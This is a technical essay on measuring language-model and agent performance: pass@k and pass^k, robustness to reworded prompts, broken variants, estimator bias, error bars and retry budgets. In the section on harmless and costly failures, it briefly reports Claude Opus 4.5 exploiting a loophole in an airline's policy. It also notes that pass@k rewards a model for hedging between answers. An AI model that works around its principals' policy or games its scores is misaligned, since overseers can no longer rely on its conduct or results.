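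Comparing many models could help. If most of them solve nine instances and fail the same tenth, that instance is probably harder or faulty. If each model fails a different instance, the failures are better evidence about the models. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) separates variation due to items, prompt variants and repeated runs, but its method requires all variants to measure the same thing, with the same task content and answer format. DynaMath's instances don't meet that condition because their content changes.

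Kirtane, Khanna and Relan (2025), in *MathRobust-LV*, tried to hold the difficulty constant. They wrote four variants of each of 130 school-level mathematics problems, changing the names, settings and variables but keeping the numbers and the method of solution. GPT-5 solved 97.7% of the originals and 96.9% of the variants, while OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B, a much smaller model, fell from 75.4% to 63.8%.

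The paper doesn't report an all-variants score, but GPT-5 must have solved all four variants of between 88% and 97% of the problems. It failed 16 of the 520 variants, which gives 88% if those failures were on 16 different problems and 97% if they were all on four. Even this good result needs a control, because each variant was run only once and some of the failures could easily disappear on a second try.

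### One bad variant in fifty

A variant may also be impossible to solve as written, perhaps because a paraphrase has dropped a condition or the answer key no longer fits the question. A few such faults lower an average over all variants only slightly, but under an all-must-pass rule, a single one makes the model fail the whole group.

The table shows how often a group contains at least one broken variant if faults occur independently.

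| Variants per group | 0.5% broken | 2% broken | 10% broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2% | 10% | 41% |
| 10 | 5% | 18% | 65% |
| 38 | 17% | 54% | 98% |
| 50 | 22% | 64% | 99% |

If 2% of variants are broken and each group contains fifty, a perfect model would have a worst-case score of only 36%. It would score 100% on the repeated-original control, which never uses the broken variants, so the whole gap would look like sensitivity to wording.

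The result depends on faults being independent. If the broken 2% of variants were all in 2% of the tasks, a perfect model would score 98%. Real faults probably fall between these two cases, since some prompts are harder to paraphrase safely than others.

In *ReCode*'s human check, five people who knew Python compared 150 changed prompts with their originals and rated the meaning of each as exactly preserved, slightly changed or totally changed. For 90% of the pairs, at least three people chose "exactly preserved".

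That figure is reassuring for an average score, but less so for a docstring category in which a model must solve 38 changed prompts per task. If the other 10% were all unsolvable and spread independently, a perfect model would score about 2%. CodeGen-16B-mono, a weak model by today's standards, scored 12.8%, so most of those changes can't have made the prompts unsolvable. When a description is slightly changed, a model can often still work from the function name and examples. But even if only 1% of the prompts were unsolvable, a perfect model would score about 68%.

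MathRobust-LV shows how easily a broken variant can get past review. Kirtane and colleagues used two language models to write the variants and checked them by hand. Their main example starts with two dog walkers who have 16 and 12 dogs. The ratio of their pay would be the same if the first walker took on 4x additional dogs or if x dogs moved from the second walker to the first. The answer is x = 5.

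In the rewritten version, Alice has 16 first editions and Bob has 12 signed copies. The ratio of her first editions to his signed copies would be the same if she acquired 4y more first editions or if he gave her y of his signed copies. The answer key still gives y as 5. But receiving signed copies doesn't give Alice more first editions, so the correct answer is 8. The ratio would then be 48 to 12 in the first case and 16 to 4 in the second, which are both 4 to 1.

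In a preliminary test on a single question, apparently this one, GPT-4o and o1-mini solved the original and two lighter rewrites in all five runs. On this version, GPT-4o succeeded in one run and o1-mini in none. Both also failed all five runs on another rewrite, which had the same problem because it turned the dogs into two different crops. The models' answers aren't published, so they may have made other mistakes. The paper's appendix prints several of the versions with "x more" where "4x more" should be, so we can't be sure exactly what the models were given. Still, the models may look extremely sensitive to wording partly because accurate readings of the question didn't match the answer key.

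All-variants scores can still be used to rank models when some variants are broken, because every model faces the same ones. If every model fails a broken variant, its task drops out of the comparison without favouring any of them, and the remaining tasks can still separate strong models from weak ones. This doesn't justify calling a particular model fragile because its score is low. The ranking is also unfair when a fault, like the one in the book problem, gives credit to a model that overlooks the change and penalises one that notices it.

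In an earlier version of JudgeSense, one template asked the reverse question, so the same answer meant the opposite. This made all the judges appear less consistent than they were. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew that version. The new one automatically checks that both wordings request the same set of answers and that neither reverses the question. They acknowledge that these checks can't prove that two instructions ask for the same judgement, and no independent person or model has rated the 40 instruction pairs for equivalence.

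Evaluators can also validate the variants more thoroughly, but to keep 95% of groups of fifty free of faults, no more than about 0.1% of the variants can be broken. A spot check can't establish a rate that low. If a random sample of 150 variants contained no faults, the true rate could still be as high as 2%. A more practical approach is to inspect the variants that decide the score, starting with tasks where a strong model fails only one or two variants.

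The checker also needs inspection. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates on six benchmarks. It attributes much of the reported sensitivity to rigid scoring methods that reject correct answers worded differently. Using a language model as the judge greatly reduced the variation between templates. However, JudgeSense shows that the judge's verdict can also depend on how its instructions are phrased.

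The easiest remedy is a more lenient pass mark. If 2% of the variants are broken, requiring 48 successes out of 50 instead of all 50 raises a perfect model's score from 36% to 92%. But a task can then also pass with two real failures. A model that always fails when a request contains a double negative would pass if only two of the fifty variants had one. A lenient threshold is a sensible way to summarise results from imperfect variants, but it can't replace looking at the failures.

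### Does robustness come with competence?

In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) argue that robustness needs less separate attention because it improves as models master a task. They tested nine open-weight models on six datasets, ranging from sentiment in film reviews to graduate-level science questions. They ran 100 examples from each dataset under all 24 combinations of two prompt templates, two numbers of worked examples, three noise settings and two temperatures.

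Their main measure counts an example as robust only if the model gives the same answer in all 24 configurations. Average accuracy explained 92.4% of the variation in this measure across models and datasets. On IMDB, the film-review dataset, the models were 95 to 97% accurate and gave consistent answers on 81 to 94% of the examples.

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues compare the results with a random baseline to show that high accuracy alone wouldn't produce them by chance. The baseline is the consistency a model would have if its chance of success on every example equaled its average accuracy. It is only 33 to 54% for IMDB and practically zero for datasets with accuracy below about 80%. The models' actual consistency is higher than the baseline in every case.

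This is a weak test, because real examples differ in difficulty. If a model always answers 92% of the examples correctly and always gives the same wrong answer to the rest, its consistency is 100%. The baseline for the same accuracy is 0.92^24, or 14%. Repeating a single configuration 24 times would be a much better comparison. The models ran at temperatures of 0.2 and 0.6, so repetition would also show how much of the inconsistency comes from random sampling.

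Like the Princeton consistency metric, this measure gives a high score to a model that fails the same way every time. The problem is clearest in ToRR, a set of table-reading tests that the paper uses as further evidence. ToRR measures robustness by how little the scores for each example vary. On one of its datasets, FinQA, Llama 3.1 8B had an accuracy of 4% and the highest robustness of all 14 models, at 0.63.

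The 92.4% figure also covers datasets on which accuracy ranged from 34 to 97%. It shows that models are more consistent on easy datasets than on hard ones, but someone choosing between two models wants to know how they differ on the same dataset. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were within a point of each other in accuracy, but the larger model was consistent on 78% of examples and the smaller one on 56%.

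The paper makes a better case that no particular kind of change is responsible. Changing the template, the noise, the number of worked examples or the temperature had very little effect on average accuracy, and Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude that the changes act like arbitrary noise. That is consistent with the re-rolling of borderline tasks described earlier. But averages don't show gains and losses that cancel out across tasks, which an all-variants score would reveal.

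Their argument weakens the idea that robustness is a fixed trait that a model carries from one task to another. Separate robustness scores still add information, except when accuracy is very close to perfect. If a model fails a fraction f of all its runs across 24 configurations, those failures can affect at most a fraction 24f of the examples. Its average accuracy would therefore have to be about 99.8% to guarantee success in every configuration on 95% of the examples. At the 97% that the best models reached on IMDB, success in every configuration is guaranteed on only 28% of the examples, so the actual share has to be measured.

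## How many runs are needed, and how certain is the score?

Each run of a task adds the same amount of information about its average success rate. A score that requires k successes uses the same runs less efficiently. For example, if an evaluator runs a task ten times to measure pass^10, the ten runs together give only one yes-or-no result.

Milletarì and Kundu derive an exact formula for how much the counting estimate of pass^k varies from one evaluation to the next. For one task with success probability p and n runs, the variance is

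Σ [C(k, r) · C(n−k, k−r) / C(n, k)] · (p^(2k−r) − p^(2k)), summed over r from 1 to k

The counting estimator averages over every set of k runs, including sets that overlap. The bracketed term in the variance formula is the chance that two randomly chosen sets share exactly r runs. Sets that share many runs tend to pass or fail together, so averaging over them removes less noise. When k = n, there is only one set, and the variance is p^k(1 − p^k), the same as for a single coin flip that succeeds with probability p^k. Replacing p with 1 − p gives the variance for pass@k.

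The table shows the formula's results for ten runs of one task with k = 5. The number after each ± is the standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the true value.

| p | Average success | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.20 ± 0.13 | 0.67 ± 0.29 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 ± 0.16 | 0.97 ± 0.07 | 0.03 ± 0.07 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 ± 0.13 | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 0.33 ± 0.29 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 ± 0.07 | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 0.77 ± 0.29 |

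Pass^5 is hard to measure on tasks that the model usually solves, and pass@5 is hard to measure on tasks that it usually fails. If the model has a 0.95 chance of solving a task on each run, the standard error of pass^5 is about four times that of average success. Averaging over 100 such tasks divides both errors by ten, to 0.03 for pass^5 and 0.007 for average success.

Because p is unknown, evaluators use c/n in its place in the variance formula. If the model succeeds on every run of a task, this gives a standard error of zero, but Milletarì and Kundu point out that this doesn't mean the model can never fail.

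### Which way does the plug-in estimate err?

The plug-in estimate of pass^k is (c/n)^k, where c is the number of successes in n runs. This estimate is too high on average because p^k curves upwards as the success rate p increases, which means a lucky set of runs raises the estimate by more than an equally unlucky set lowers it. Pass@k curves the other way, so its plug-in estimate is too low on average, as Chen and colleagues showed when they introduced the counting estimator for pass@k.

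With eight successes in ten runs, pass^8 is 2.2% by the counting estimator and 16.8% by the plug-in. If p is 0.8, the true value is also 16.8%. But ten runs at p = 0.8 often produce nine or ten successes, and the plug-in then gives 43% or 100%. Its average over many repeated sets of ten runs would be 28.7%.

The counting estimate averages 16.8%, which is the correct value, but it changes in large jumps. It is 100% after ten successes, 20% after nine, 2.2% after eight and zero after fewer. For a single task, the two estimates are about equally noisy. Averaging over hundreds of tasks reduces the noise but not the other estimate's bias, so the counting estimate is better for a benchmark score.

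This bias affects most of Thinkingbox's published pass^20 scores, which are plug-in estimates from 20 runs. If an agent had p = 0.95 on every task, its true pass^20 would be 36%, but the plug-in estimate would average 52%. The bias shrinks as n grows, so the same agent's plug-in score tends to fall when the evaluator adds runs.

### What does a perfect record prove?

If a model solves a task on all n runs, the one-sided 95% lower bound on p, its probability of success on each run, is 0.05^(1/n). At that value of p, the model would succeed on all n runs 5% of the time, since p^n = 0.05.

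| Successes in a row | Lower bound on p |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.74 |
| 20 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 0.97 |
| 299 | 0.99 |

Twenty successes in 20 runs show only that p, the chance of success on each run, is probably above 0.86. At p = 0.86, the next 20 runs would all succeed about 5% of the time. One failure in 20 lowers the bound to 0.78. Showing that an agent succeeds at least 99% of the time on one task takes about 300 runs without a failure.

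The same calculation applies to tasks that a model fails in every run. After 20 failures in 20 runs, p could still be as high as 0.14, and a model with that p would solve the task at least once in 20 new runs 95% of the time.

With 500 tasks, the share that the model passed on all 20 runs is a good estimate of the benchmark's pass^20, because lucky and unlucky tasks balance out. The list of tasks it passed every time is much less certain, and some would drop off the list if the evaluator repeated the experiment.

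### The lowest of several averages

An evaluator who runs each variant several times may want to report the success rate on the worst one. The lowest observed average usually underestimates the true rate, because it tends to come from a variant that failed more often than expected by chance.

If a task has ten wordings, each with a true success rate of p = 0.8, and each is run ten times, the lowest of the ten observed rates is 0.59 on average. Chance alone therefore makes it look as if one wording lowers the model's success rate by 20 points. Averaging each wording's results over tasks before taking the minimum reduces this error, but with 200 tasks and one run of each wording per task, the worst wording's benchmark average would still be about four points too low.

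*AgentWorld* (Agarwal, Das and colleagues, 2026) varies the simulated user's personality instead of the prompt's wording, and reports pass rates of 50% and 100% for different personas on the same task. Its customer-support experiment has 19 simulations across five tasks and four personas, so one or two runs can produce a gap of that size.

One remedy is to choose the worst variant using half of the runs and measure it on the other half. The second half gives an unbiased estimate of that variant's success rate, although another variant may be worse. The all-variants score doesn't need this correction. It measures how often every variant succeeds rather than the lowest success rate, and with one run of each variant, the observed share of complete successes is right on average.

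### Error bars from whole tasks

The simplest way to put an error bar on any of these scores is to resample whole tasks. Each resample of a 200-task benchmark consists of 200 tasks drawn at random with replacement, so some tasks appear more than once and others not at all. It includes the results for every variant and run of each drawn task. Recomputing the score on a few thousand resamples gives a range of scores, and the middle 95% of them form an approximate 95% interval.

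Each table must stay whole because its outcomes are related. Five variants with four runs each give 20 outcomes, but if the model can't do the task, all 20 will be failures. Treating them as 20 separate tasks greatly overstates the amount of evidence.

Milletarì and Kundu show this with simulated data. They drew success probabilities for 20 tasks evenly between 0 and 1 and simulated 20 runs of each. The average was 0.48 either way, but its standard error was 0.073 when they kept the tasks separate and 0.025 when they pooled all 400 outcomes.

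Their framework arranges results in levels: runs within tasks, and tasks within scenarios such as retail or banking. At each level, the variance of an average has two parts. For M tasks with n runs each,

variance of average success = V / M + E[p(1 − p)] / (M · n)

where V is the variance of p between tasks and E[p(1 − p)] is the average variance between runs of the same task. More runs reduce only the second part. In the simulated population, one run per task would give a standard error of 0.112, 20 runs 0.068, and an unlimited number 0.065. Evaluators can apply the same step again to average over scenarios, or use it for pass^k by replacing p with p^k and the run variance with the formula at the start of this section.

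The error bar should reflect the scope of the claim. If the claim is only about the model's score on the benchmark's own tasks, the error bar needs to include only run-to-run variation, which can be made arbitrarily small with enough runs. If the claim extends to similar tasks outside the benchmark, the error bar must also include variation between tasks. Resampling whole tasks accounts for both sources of variation, but it assumes that the tasks are independent draws from some population. If several tasks share a codebase, the evaluator should resample whole codebases instead.

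Resampling the runs inside each task as well shifts the resampled scores away from the original estimate. A resampled row can contain the same run twice, and the counting estimator treats the copies as separate runs. Its average over many resamples then equals the plug-in estimate. For a task with eight successes in ten runs, the resampled pass^8 values would centre on 16.8% instead of 2.2%.

Milletarì and Kundu also apply the framework to Qwen3.8-27B on Thinkingbox, before and after reinforcement fine-tuning, which is further training that rewards successful runs. Average success rose by 4 to 14.5 points in all five scenarios. Pass@20 hardly changed, but the estimates of pass^5 and pass^20 rose. The training seems to have made the model more consistent on tasks it could already solve, without enabling it to solve many new ones.

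The largest gain was in banking support, where average success rose from 0.479 ± 0.030 to 0.624 ± 0.034. The paper gives the difference as 0.145 ± 0.012. This error bar is smaller than the other two because both versions of the model faced the same tasks, so differences in difficulty cancel out. But run-to-run noise alone would produce an error bar of about 0.012 with 20 runs per task, so the figure appears to leave out how much the gain varies from task to task. Success improved on 69 of the 104 banking tasks and fell on 28, so that variation is considerable, and the uncertainty for new banking tasks is larger than 0.012.

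The paper counts 46 banking tasks whose individual change is statistically significant. Some of these changes may be due to chance, because the test relies on an approximation that is unreliable for small counts. An increase from 16 successes in 20 to 20 in 20 would count as significant under this test, although Fisher's exact test, which doesn't use the approximation, gives a p-value of 0.11.

### Comparing two settings task by task

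The difference between two pass^k scores doesn't show how many tasks changed. If one setting has 20 more reliable tasks than another, it may have gained 20 and lost none, or gained 70 and lost 50. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses two paired tests, which compare each task's results under the two settings.

The first is McNemar's test. A task counts as reliable if all its runs succeed. The test compares b, the number of tasks that become reliable in the new setting, with c, the number that stop being reliable. The test statistic is (b − c)² / (b + c), and a value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. Tasks that don't change status don't affect the statistic.

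The second, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, also counts partial progress. It takes the change in the number of successes on each task, drops the zeros, ranks the rest by size and adds up the ranks of the increases. A task that improves from one success in three runs to two affects this test but not McNemar's.

The study used OSWorld, a set of tasks on a computer desktop, with three runs per task in each setting. Repeated runs matter on these tasks. Over ten runs, one of the study's agents, built on GPT-5, solved about 78% of the tasks at least once but only 36% every time. The table shows three of the experiments, with an asterisk marking each significant result.

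| Change | Model | pass^3 before and after | Net change in reliable tasks | Change in successes per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmetic changes to the desktop | GPT-5 | 45.4% → 41.6% | −10 | −0.033 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.2% → 55.7% | −20* | −0.080* |
| | Kimi K2.5 | 35.7% → 35.5% | −1 | +0.025 |
| Clearer instructions | GPT-5 | 45.4% → 57.6% | +48* | +0.327* |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.2% → 67.3% | +22* | +0.089 |
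| | Kimi K2.5 | 35.7% → 38.2% | +9 | +0.141* |
| Clearer instructions, plus a plan based on earlier runs | GPT-5 | 57.6% → 61.8% | +15 | +0.086* |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67.3% → 63.2% | −15* | −0.055* |
| | Kimi K2.5 | 38.2% → 43.5% | +19* | +0.036 |

(The net changes fit a set of 361 tasks. For GPT-5 they also imply a starting score near 44.3%, about a point below the published one.)

Either of the two tests can show an improvement when the other doesn't. Clearer instructions significantly raised Kimi's success counts but didn't make many more tasks reliable. Adding a plan made 19 more tasks reliable but barely changed average success, so Kimi's successes became more concentrated in particular tasks.

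The plans also show that significance depends on how many tasks changed status. GPT-5 had a net gain of 15 reliable tasks and Claude had a net loss of 15, but only Claude's result is significant. The formula implies that fewer than 59 of Claude's tasks changed status, while at least 59 of GPT-5's did.

The desktop experiment comes close to the control recommended earlier for variants. The baseline is three runs on the original desktop. The comparison keeps the first of those runs and adds one run on each of two altered desktops. Both scores require three successes, so Claude's drop of 5.5 points can't come from having more chances to fail.

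Removing randomness from decoding had mixed effects on three smaller models. Qwen3-VL-8B reliably solved a net 20 fewer tasks, while OpenCUA and UI-TARS-1.5 reliably solved a net 20 and 19 more. All three still scored lower on pass^3 than on single runs, so some of the variation must come from something other than decoding, such as the timing of the desktop.

The gains from clearer instructions need careful interpretation because a language model rewrote the instructions after seeing the code that checks the result, so the new instructions partly revealed what the code checks for. The gains still support the claim that vague instructions cause some of the inconsistency. Letting agents retry up to five times with feedback from a simulated user produced an even larger gain. Kimi's pass^3 rose from 35.7% to 63.4%, but one "run" in that setting can contain six attempts.

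Three successes in three runs is a weak standard for calling a task reliable. A task that the model solves in 80% of runs meets it about half the time, which means many tasks change status between settings by chance alone. McNemar's test accounts for this, but can then detect only a large net change. The study's tables contain 48 tests at the 5% level, and two or three would be significant by chance even if changing the settings had no effect.

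### A Bayesian estimate of average success

Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, object that pass@k ranks models unstably when runs are few, and propose replacing it. Their method starts from a uniform prior, which treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely before the first run. After c successes in n runs, the updated distribution (the posterior) is a Beta distribution with parameters c + 1 and n − c + 1. Its mean is

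p̃ = (c + 1) / (n + 2)

This amounts to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. Eight successes in ten give 0.75, and 20 in 20 give 0.955. The benchmark score is the average of p̃ over the M tasks, and its variance is

σ² = Σ p̃(1 − p̃) / (M² · (n + 3)), summed over tasks

Unlike the plug-in error bar, this one stays above zero even when every run succeeds. It covers only run-to-run noise on a fixed set of tasks, so it doesn't replace resampling tasks.

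The method also works for answers with several grades. The evaluator chooses how much each grade is worth, and the prior is a Dirichlet distribution, which adds one imaginary answer of each grade. Real runs of an earlier version of the model can also serve as prior data. In simulations, this improved the ranking when the new version had few runs, but too much old data made the ranking worse once there were more new runs.

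To compare two models, Hariri and colleagues divide the difference between their scores by √(σ₁² + σ₂²). A ratio of 1.645 means 95% confidence that the two models are ranked correctly.

With a uniform prior, the benchmark score is (1 + n · a) / (n + 2), where a is ordinary average success. For a given n, the score rises whenever a rises, so the Bayesian ranking is the same as the ranking by average success. The Bayesian method adds an error bar, and all the ranking results below apply equally to a plain average.

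Hariri and colleagues ran models 80 times on each question from four mathematics competitions. They measured how many runs each score needed before its ranking of eleven models matched the final ranking and stopped changing. On HMMT, average success needed 44 runs and the best pass@k score needed about 70. On BrUMO, they needed 27 and 49. On AIME 2025, the ranking had not settled after 80 runs. With 20 models, it did not settle on any of the four competitions.

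Telling two similar models apart takes many runs, whichever score is used. In a 30-question test, two simulated models had true averages of 60.8% and 62.1%. With 80 runs per question, the better model scored higher 84% of the time. Raising that to 95% took 199 runs per question, or nearly 6,000 runs per model.

### Is pass^k just as unstable?

In the same experiments, pass^k and G-Pass@k also needed more runs than average success to match the final order. But Hariri and colleagues define that order as the ranking by average success after 80 runs, so a score that measures something else will differ from it even with perfect data. GPT-6 Astra was fifth on Thinkingbox by average success and second by pass^20, and this test would count the difference as an error. The experiments show that pass^k is a poor way to estimate average success, but they don't show how many runs it needs to reach its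 own final ranking.

Whether a score can rank two models depends on how large the gap between them is relative to the noise. Suppose one model succeeds with probability 0.90 on every task and another with 0.95, and an evaluator runs 100 tasks ten times each. The expected gap is 4.3 standard errors for average success, 4.2 for pass^5 and 0.2 for pass@5. Pass^5 is much noisier than the average, but the gap between the models is also larger, so it ranks them almost as well. Pass@5 can't rank them because it is nearly 100% for both.

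For two models at 5% and 10%, the roles of pass@5 and pass^5 are exactly reversed, and pass^5 is useless for telling the models apart. The objection therefore applies to pass@k on easy benchmarks and to pass^k on hard ones. Setting k close to n makes either score worse at separating models. With k = 10, pass^k separates the two strong models by 3.7 standard errors instead of 4.2.

Milletarì and Kundu give an exact formula for the variance of pass@k, which answers the objection that none exists. A Bayesian version of pass^k is also possible, but a uniform prior is a bad choice. With that prior, averaging p^20 over the posterior for the success rate p after 20 successes in 20 runs gives 21/41, or 51%, so an agent that never failed on any task would get a pass^20 of only 51% on the whole benchmark. A prior fitted to the results on all the tasks would work better, because it could reflect how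 many tasks the agent almost always solves.

### Dividing 2,000 runs

An evaluator with 2,000 runs has to divide them between tasks, variants and repeats. Adding a level for variants to the hierarchical formula gives

variance of average success = V / M + W / (M · s) + R / (M · s · n)

for M tasks, s variants of each and n runs of each variant. V is the variance between tasks, W between variants of a task, and R between runs of a variant. The table assumes an average of 70%, with V = 0.10, W = 0.03 and R = 0.08. Standard errors are in percentage points and include the variation between tasks. The last column is the largest possible standard error for the share of tasks on which every run succeeds.

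| Design | What it can estimate | Error, average success | Error, all-must-succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tasks, 1 prompt, 1 run | average success only | 1.0 | – |
| 400 tasks, 5 variants, 1 run | all-variants score | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| 200 tasks, 1 prompt, 10 runs | pass@k and pass^k up to k = 10 | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| 200 tasks, 5 variants once each, original prompt 5 times | all-variants score and its control | 2.5 | 3.5 |
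| 100 tasks, 5 variants, 4 runs | all the combined scores up to k = 4 | 3.3 | 5.0 |
| 40 tasks, 10 variants, 5 runs | rough success rates for each variant of each task | 5.1 | 7.9 |

The first design gives the most precise average but can't measure consistency, because it runs each task only once. The second measures how often a model succeeds on all five wordings, but it can't show whether failures come from the wording or from chance. The fourth is the best of these designs for testing whether rewording lowers performance, because it includes the repeated-original control.

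The fifth design is the smallest that supports a claim about both wording and repetition. Its all-variants-all-runs score requires 20 successes per task. A difference of less than about ten points between two models on this score could easily be due to chance unless a paired test shows otherwise. The last design is for diagnosis, but even there, five successes in five runs on one variant show only that p is probably above 0.55.

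If only the overall benchmark score matters, adding tasks usually improves precision more than adding repeats, even for pass^k. Suppose the evaluator has 2,000 runs and the tasks' success probabilities p are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Running 400 tasks five times each estimates pass^5 with a standard error of 1.9 points, compared with 2.1 points for 200 tasks run ten times each. Many benchmarks don't have that many tasks, though. HumanEval has 164, so using all 2,000 runs means running each task about 12 times.

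An evaluator who needs only an all-must-succeed score can also stop each task at its first failure, since later runs can't change the result. If the score requires 20 successes, a task with p = 0.7 takes about three runs on average instead of 20, and a task with p = 0.95 takes about 13. The evaluator can use the saved runs on more tasks, but the usual formulas for average success and pass@k no longer work on the shortened records.

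## What does each score reward, and which use does it suit?

The best tasks for a developer to improve to raise a benchmark result depend on which score the benchmark uses. The table shows how many points a task's score gains, with k = 8, when the model's success probability p on that task rises by 10 percentage points.

| Change in p | Average success | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 → 0.1 | +10 | +57 | 0 |
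| 0.45 → 0.55 | +10 | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| 0.9 → 1 | +10 | 0 | +57 |

Average success rises by the same amount for all three changes. Almost all of the gain in pass@8 comes from solving a hopeless task occasionally, and almost all of the gain in pass^8 comes from removing the last failures on a task the model usually solves. Raising p from 0.1 to 0.5 would matter a great deal to a user, but it adds only 0.4 points to the task's pass^8.

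*Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) expresses this as a weight. A small gain in p raises a task's pass@k by k(1 − p)^(k−1) times that gain. At k = 8, the same gain raises pass@k nearly five million times as much at p = 0.1 as at p = 0.9. For pass^k the weight is k·p^(k−1), so the same gain raises the score more when p is already high.

Pass@k also rewards hedging. If a model narrows every task to two answers but can't tell which is right, its average success rate is the same whether it sticks to one answer or picks at random each time. Picking at random gives it a much higher pass@8, while sticking to one answer gives it a much higher pass^8.

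When a task has several variants, the all-variants score gives the most credit for improving the weakest one. If a model succeeds on one wording with probability 0.9 and on another with probability 0.5, raising the first probability by 0.1 adds 5 percentage points to the score, while raising the second by 0.1 adds 9. If the model always fails on a third wording, neither improvement changes the score.

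### Harmless and costly failures

None of these scores reflects how serious a failure is. A customer service agent that wrongly says it can't issue a refund gets a zero, and so does one that refunds the wrong customer. A better result can even be scored as a failure. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the customer a better result, but failed the written check.

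Milletarì and Kundu accept that success scores can't replace evaluating how severe the failures are. Evaluators can add a second check to every run that records whether the agent did any damage, then report the share of tasks with no damaging run in k attempts alongside ordinary pass^k. An agent that fails often but harmlessly would score well on this measure despite a low pass^k.

Successful runs can also differ in the resources they use. Milletarì and Kundu recommend reporting tool calls, retries and token usage as well, because retrying a long task can take a lot of time and computation.

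### Why weak models can look robust

Some benchmarks divide a strict score by an easier one. *ReCode*'s Robust Drop is one minus the ratio of success on every variant to success on the original prompt. DynaMath divides the share of questions solved in all ten instances by average accuracy, which gives 0.54 for GPT-4o. *SEATauBench* (Nguyen, Adila and colleagues, 2026) divides pass^3 by pass@1.

Their ratio is the chance that, after a randomly chosen successful run, two more runs of the same task would also succeed. Tasks that the agent never solves don't affect the ratio because they have no successful runs to choose from.

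The table gives three imaginary agents on a benchmark of 100 tasks.

| Agent | pass@1 | pass^3 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves 10 tasks, never solves the other 90 | 10% | 10% | 1.00 |
| The same agent, after learning to solve 20 more tasks half the time | 20% | 12.5% | 0.63 |
| Solves every task with probability 0.9 | 90% | 73% | 0.81 |

The weakest agent has a perfect ratio. When it learns something new, its ratio gets worse, even though both scores in the ratio improve.

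SEATauBench shows the problem in real results. It adapts τ²-Bench, a successor to τ-bench, to Mandarin, Vietnamese, Thai, Indonesian and Filipino. In its most demanding setting, the conversation, tool descriptions, company policies and database are all in the target language. Of the three models tested, Kimi-K2.5 had the highest pass@1 in that setting (61%) but the lowest ratio (0.59). Qwen3-235B had the lowest pass@1 and the highest ratio (0.63).

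Multiplying the ratio by pass@1 gives pass^3, which is about 36% for Kimi. The three models averaged 51% on pass@1, so Qwen's pass@1 was at most about 46% and its pass^3 at most about 29%. Kimi therefore solved more tasks in all three runs, despite its lower ratio. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a high ratio doesn't indicate high quality.

The ratio also makes the effect of language look small. It fell only from 0.66 to 0.62 between the English version and the full adaptation. But pass@1 also fell, from 62% to 51%, so pass^3, which is the ratio times pass@1, must have dropped from about 41% to 32%, a loss of more than a fifth.

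Ratios from different benchmarks aren't comparable, because the benchmarks require different numbers of successes and use different denominators. A model with p = 0.94 on every task would have a ratio of 0.88 over three attempts and 0.57 over ten. If every variant is harder than the original prompt, Robust Drop gets worse, while DynaMath's ratio may hardly change because its denominator is the average over the same instances. A ratio can help explain why a strict score is low, but it shouldn't be used to rank models.

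### Retries with a checker

Pass@k suits a system that can try several times and recognise a correct answer when it gets one. Proof checkers are close to ideal for recognising correct answers, since a proof that passes is correct. Unit tests and language-model judges sometimes accept wrong answers, and pass@k then overstates what the system delivers.

Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving a task on each try and gets up to four tries. The checker accepts every correct answer but also 10% of wrong ones, and the system delivers the first accepted answer. Each try then has a 50% chance of producing a correct answer that is accepted, a 5% chance of producing a wrong answer that is accepted, and a 45% chance of producing an answer that is rejected. The checker rejects all four answers about 4% of the time (0.45⁴). In the other 96% of cases, the delivered answer is correct with probability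 10/11 (0.5/0.55). The system therefore delivers a correct answer 87% of the time and a wrong one about 9% of the time, although pass@4 is 94%.

Weaker models suffer more from the same checker:

| p | pass@4 | Correct answer delivered | Wrong answer delivered | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | over 99.9% | 98.9% | 1.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 93.8% | 87.2% | 8.7% | 4.1% |
| 0.1 | 34.4% | 30.0% | 27.0% | 43.0% |

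More tries can't fix this. With unlimited attempts, the model at p = 0.1 would deliver a correct answer only 53% of the time, while its pass@k approached 100%. (If a checker wrongly rejects correct answers, on the other hand, more tries do help.)

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found that real checkers can put weak models at an even greater disadvantage. The study used the standard unit tests from HumanEval and MBPP as the checker, then ran the accepted programs through much more extensive tests. Weaker models had a larger share of accepted programs that failed the extended tests, mostly on tasks whose standard tests were poor. Some models couldn't have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries. The models are now obsolete. People wrote the tests, and tests generated by a language model might give different results.

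Retries can also do harm when the checker accepts wrong answers. Stroebl and colleagues gave a correct program a value of 1 and no program a value of 0, and subtracted a penalty for a wrong program that the checker accepted. The best number of tries was often five or fewer, even with no penalty for computation. When the penalty for a wrong program exceeded the value of a correct one, the best number of tries for some weak models was zero.

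An example shows why the best number of tries is finite. Suppose half the tasks have p = 0.9 and half have p = 0.1, the checker is the same as before, and a wrong answer carries a penalty of 2. The first try adds 0.40 per task on average, the second adds only 0.007, and the third subtracts 0.023. By the third try, 99% of the tasks still without an accepted answer are hard ones, and on those an accepted answer is almost as likely to be wrong as right. Pass@k still rises, from 59% with two tries to over 63% with three.

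An evaluator should set k to the number of tries the finished system will make, use the same checker as that system, and report how many correct and wrong answers it delivers. Pass@k measured with a better checker is only an upper limit on the system's success rate.

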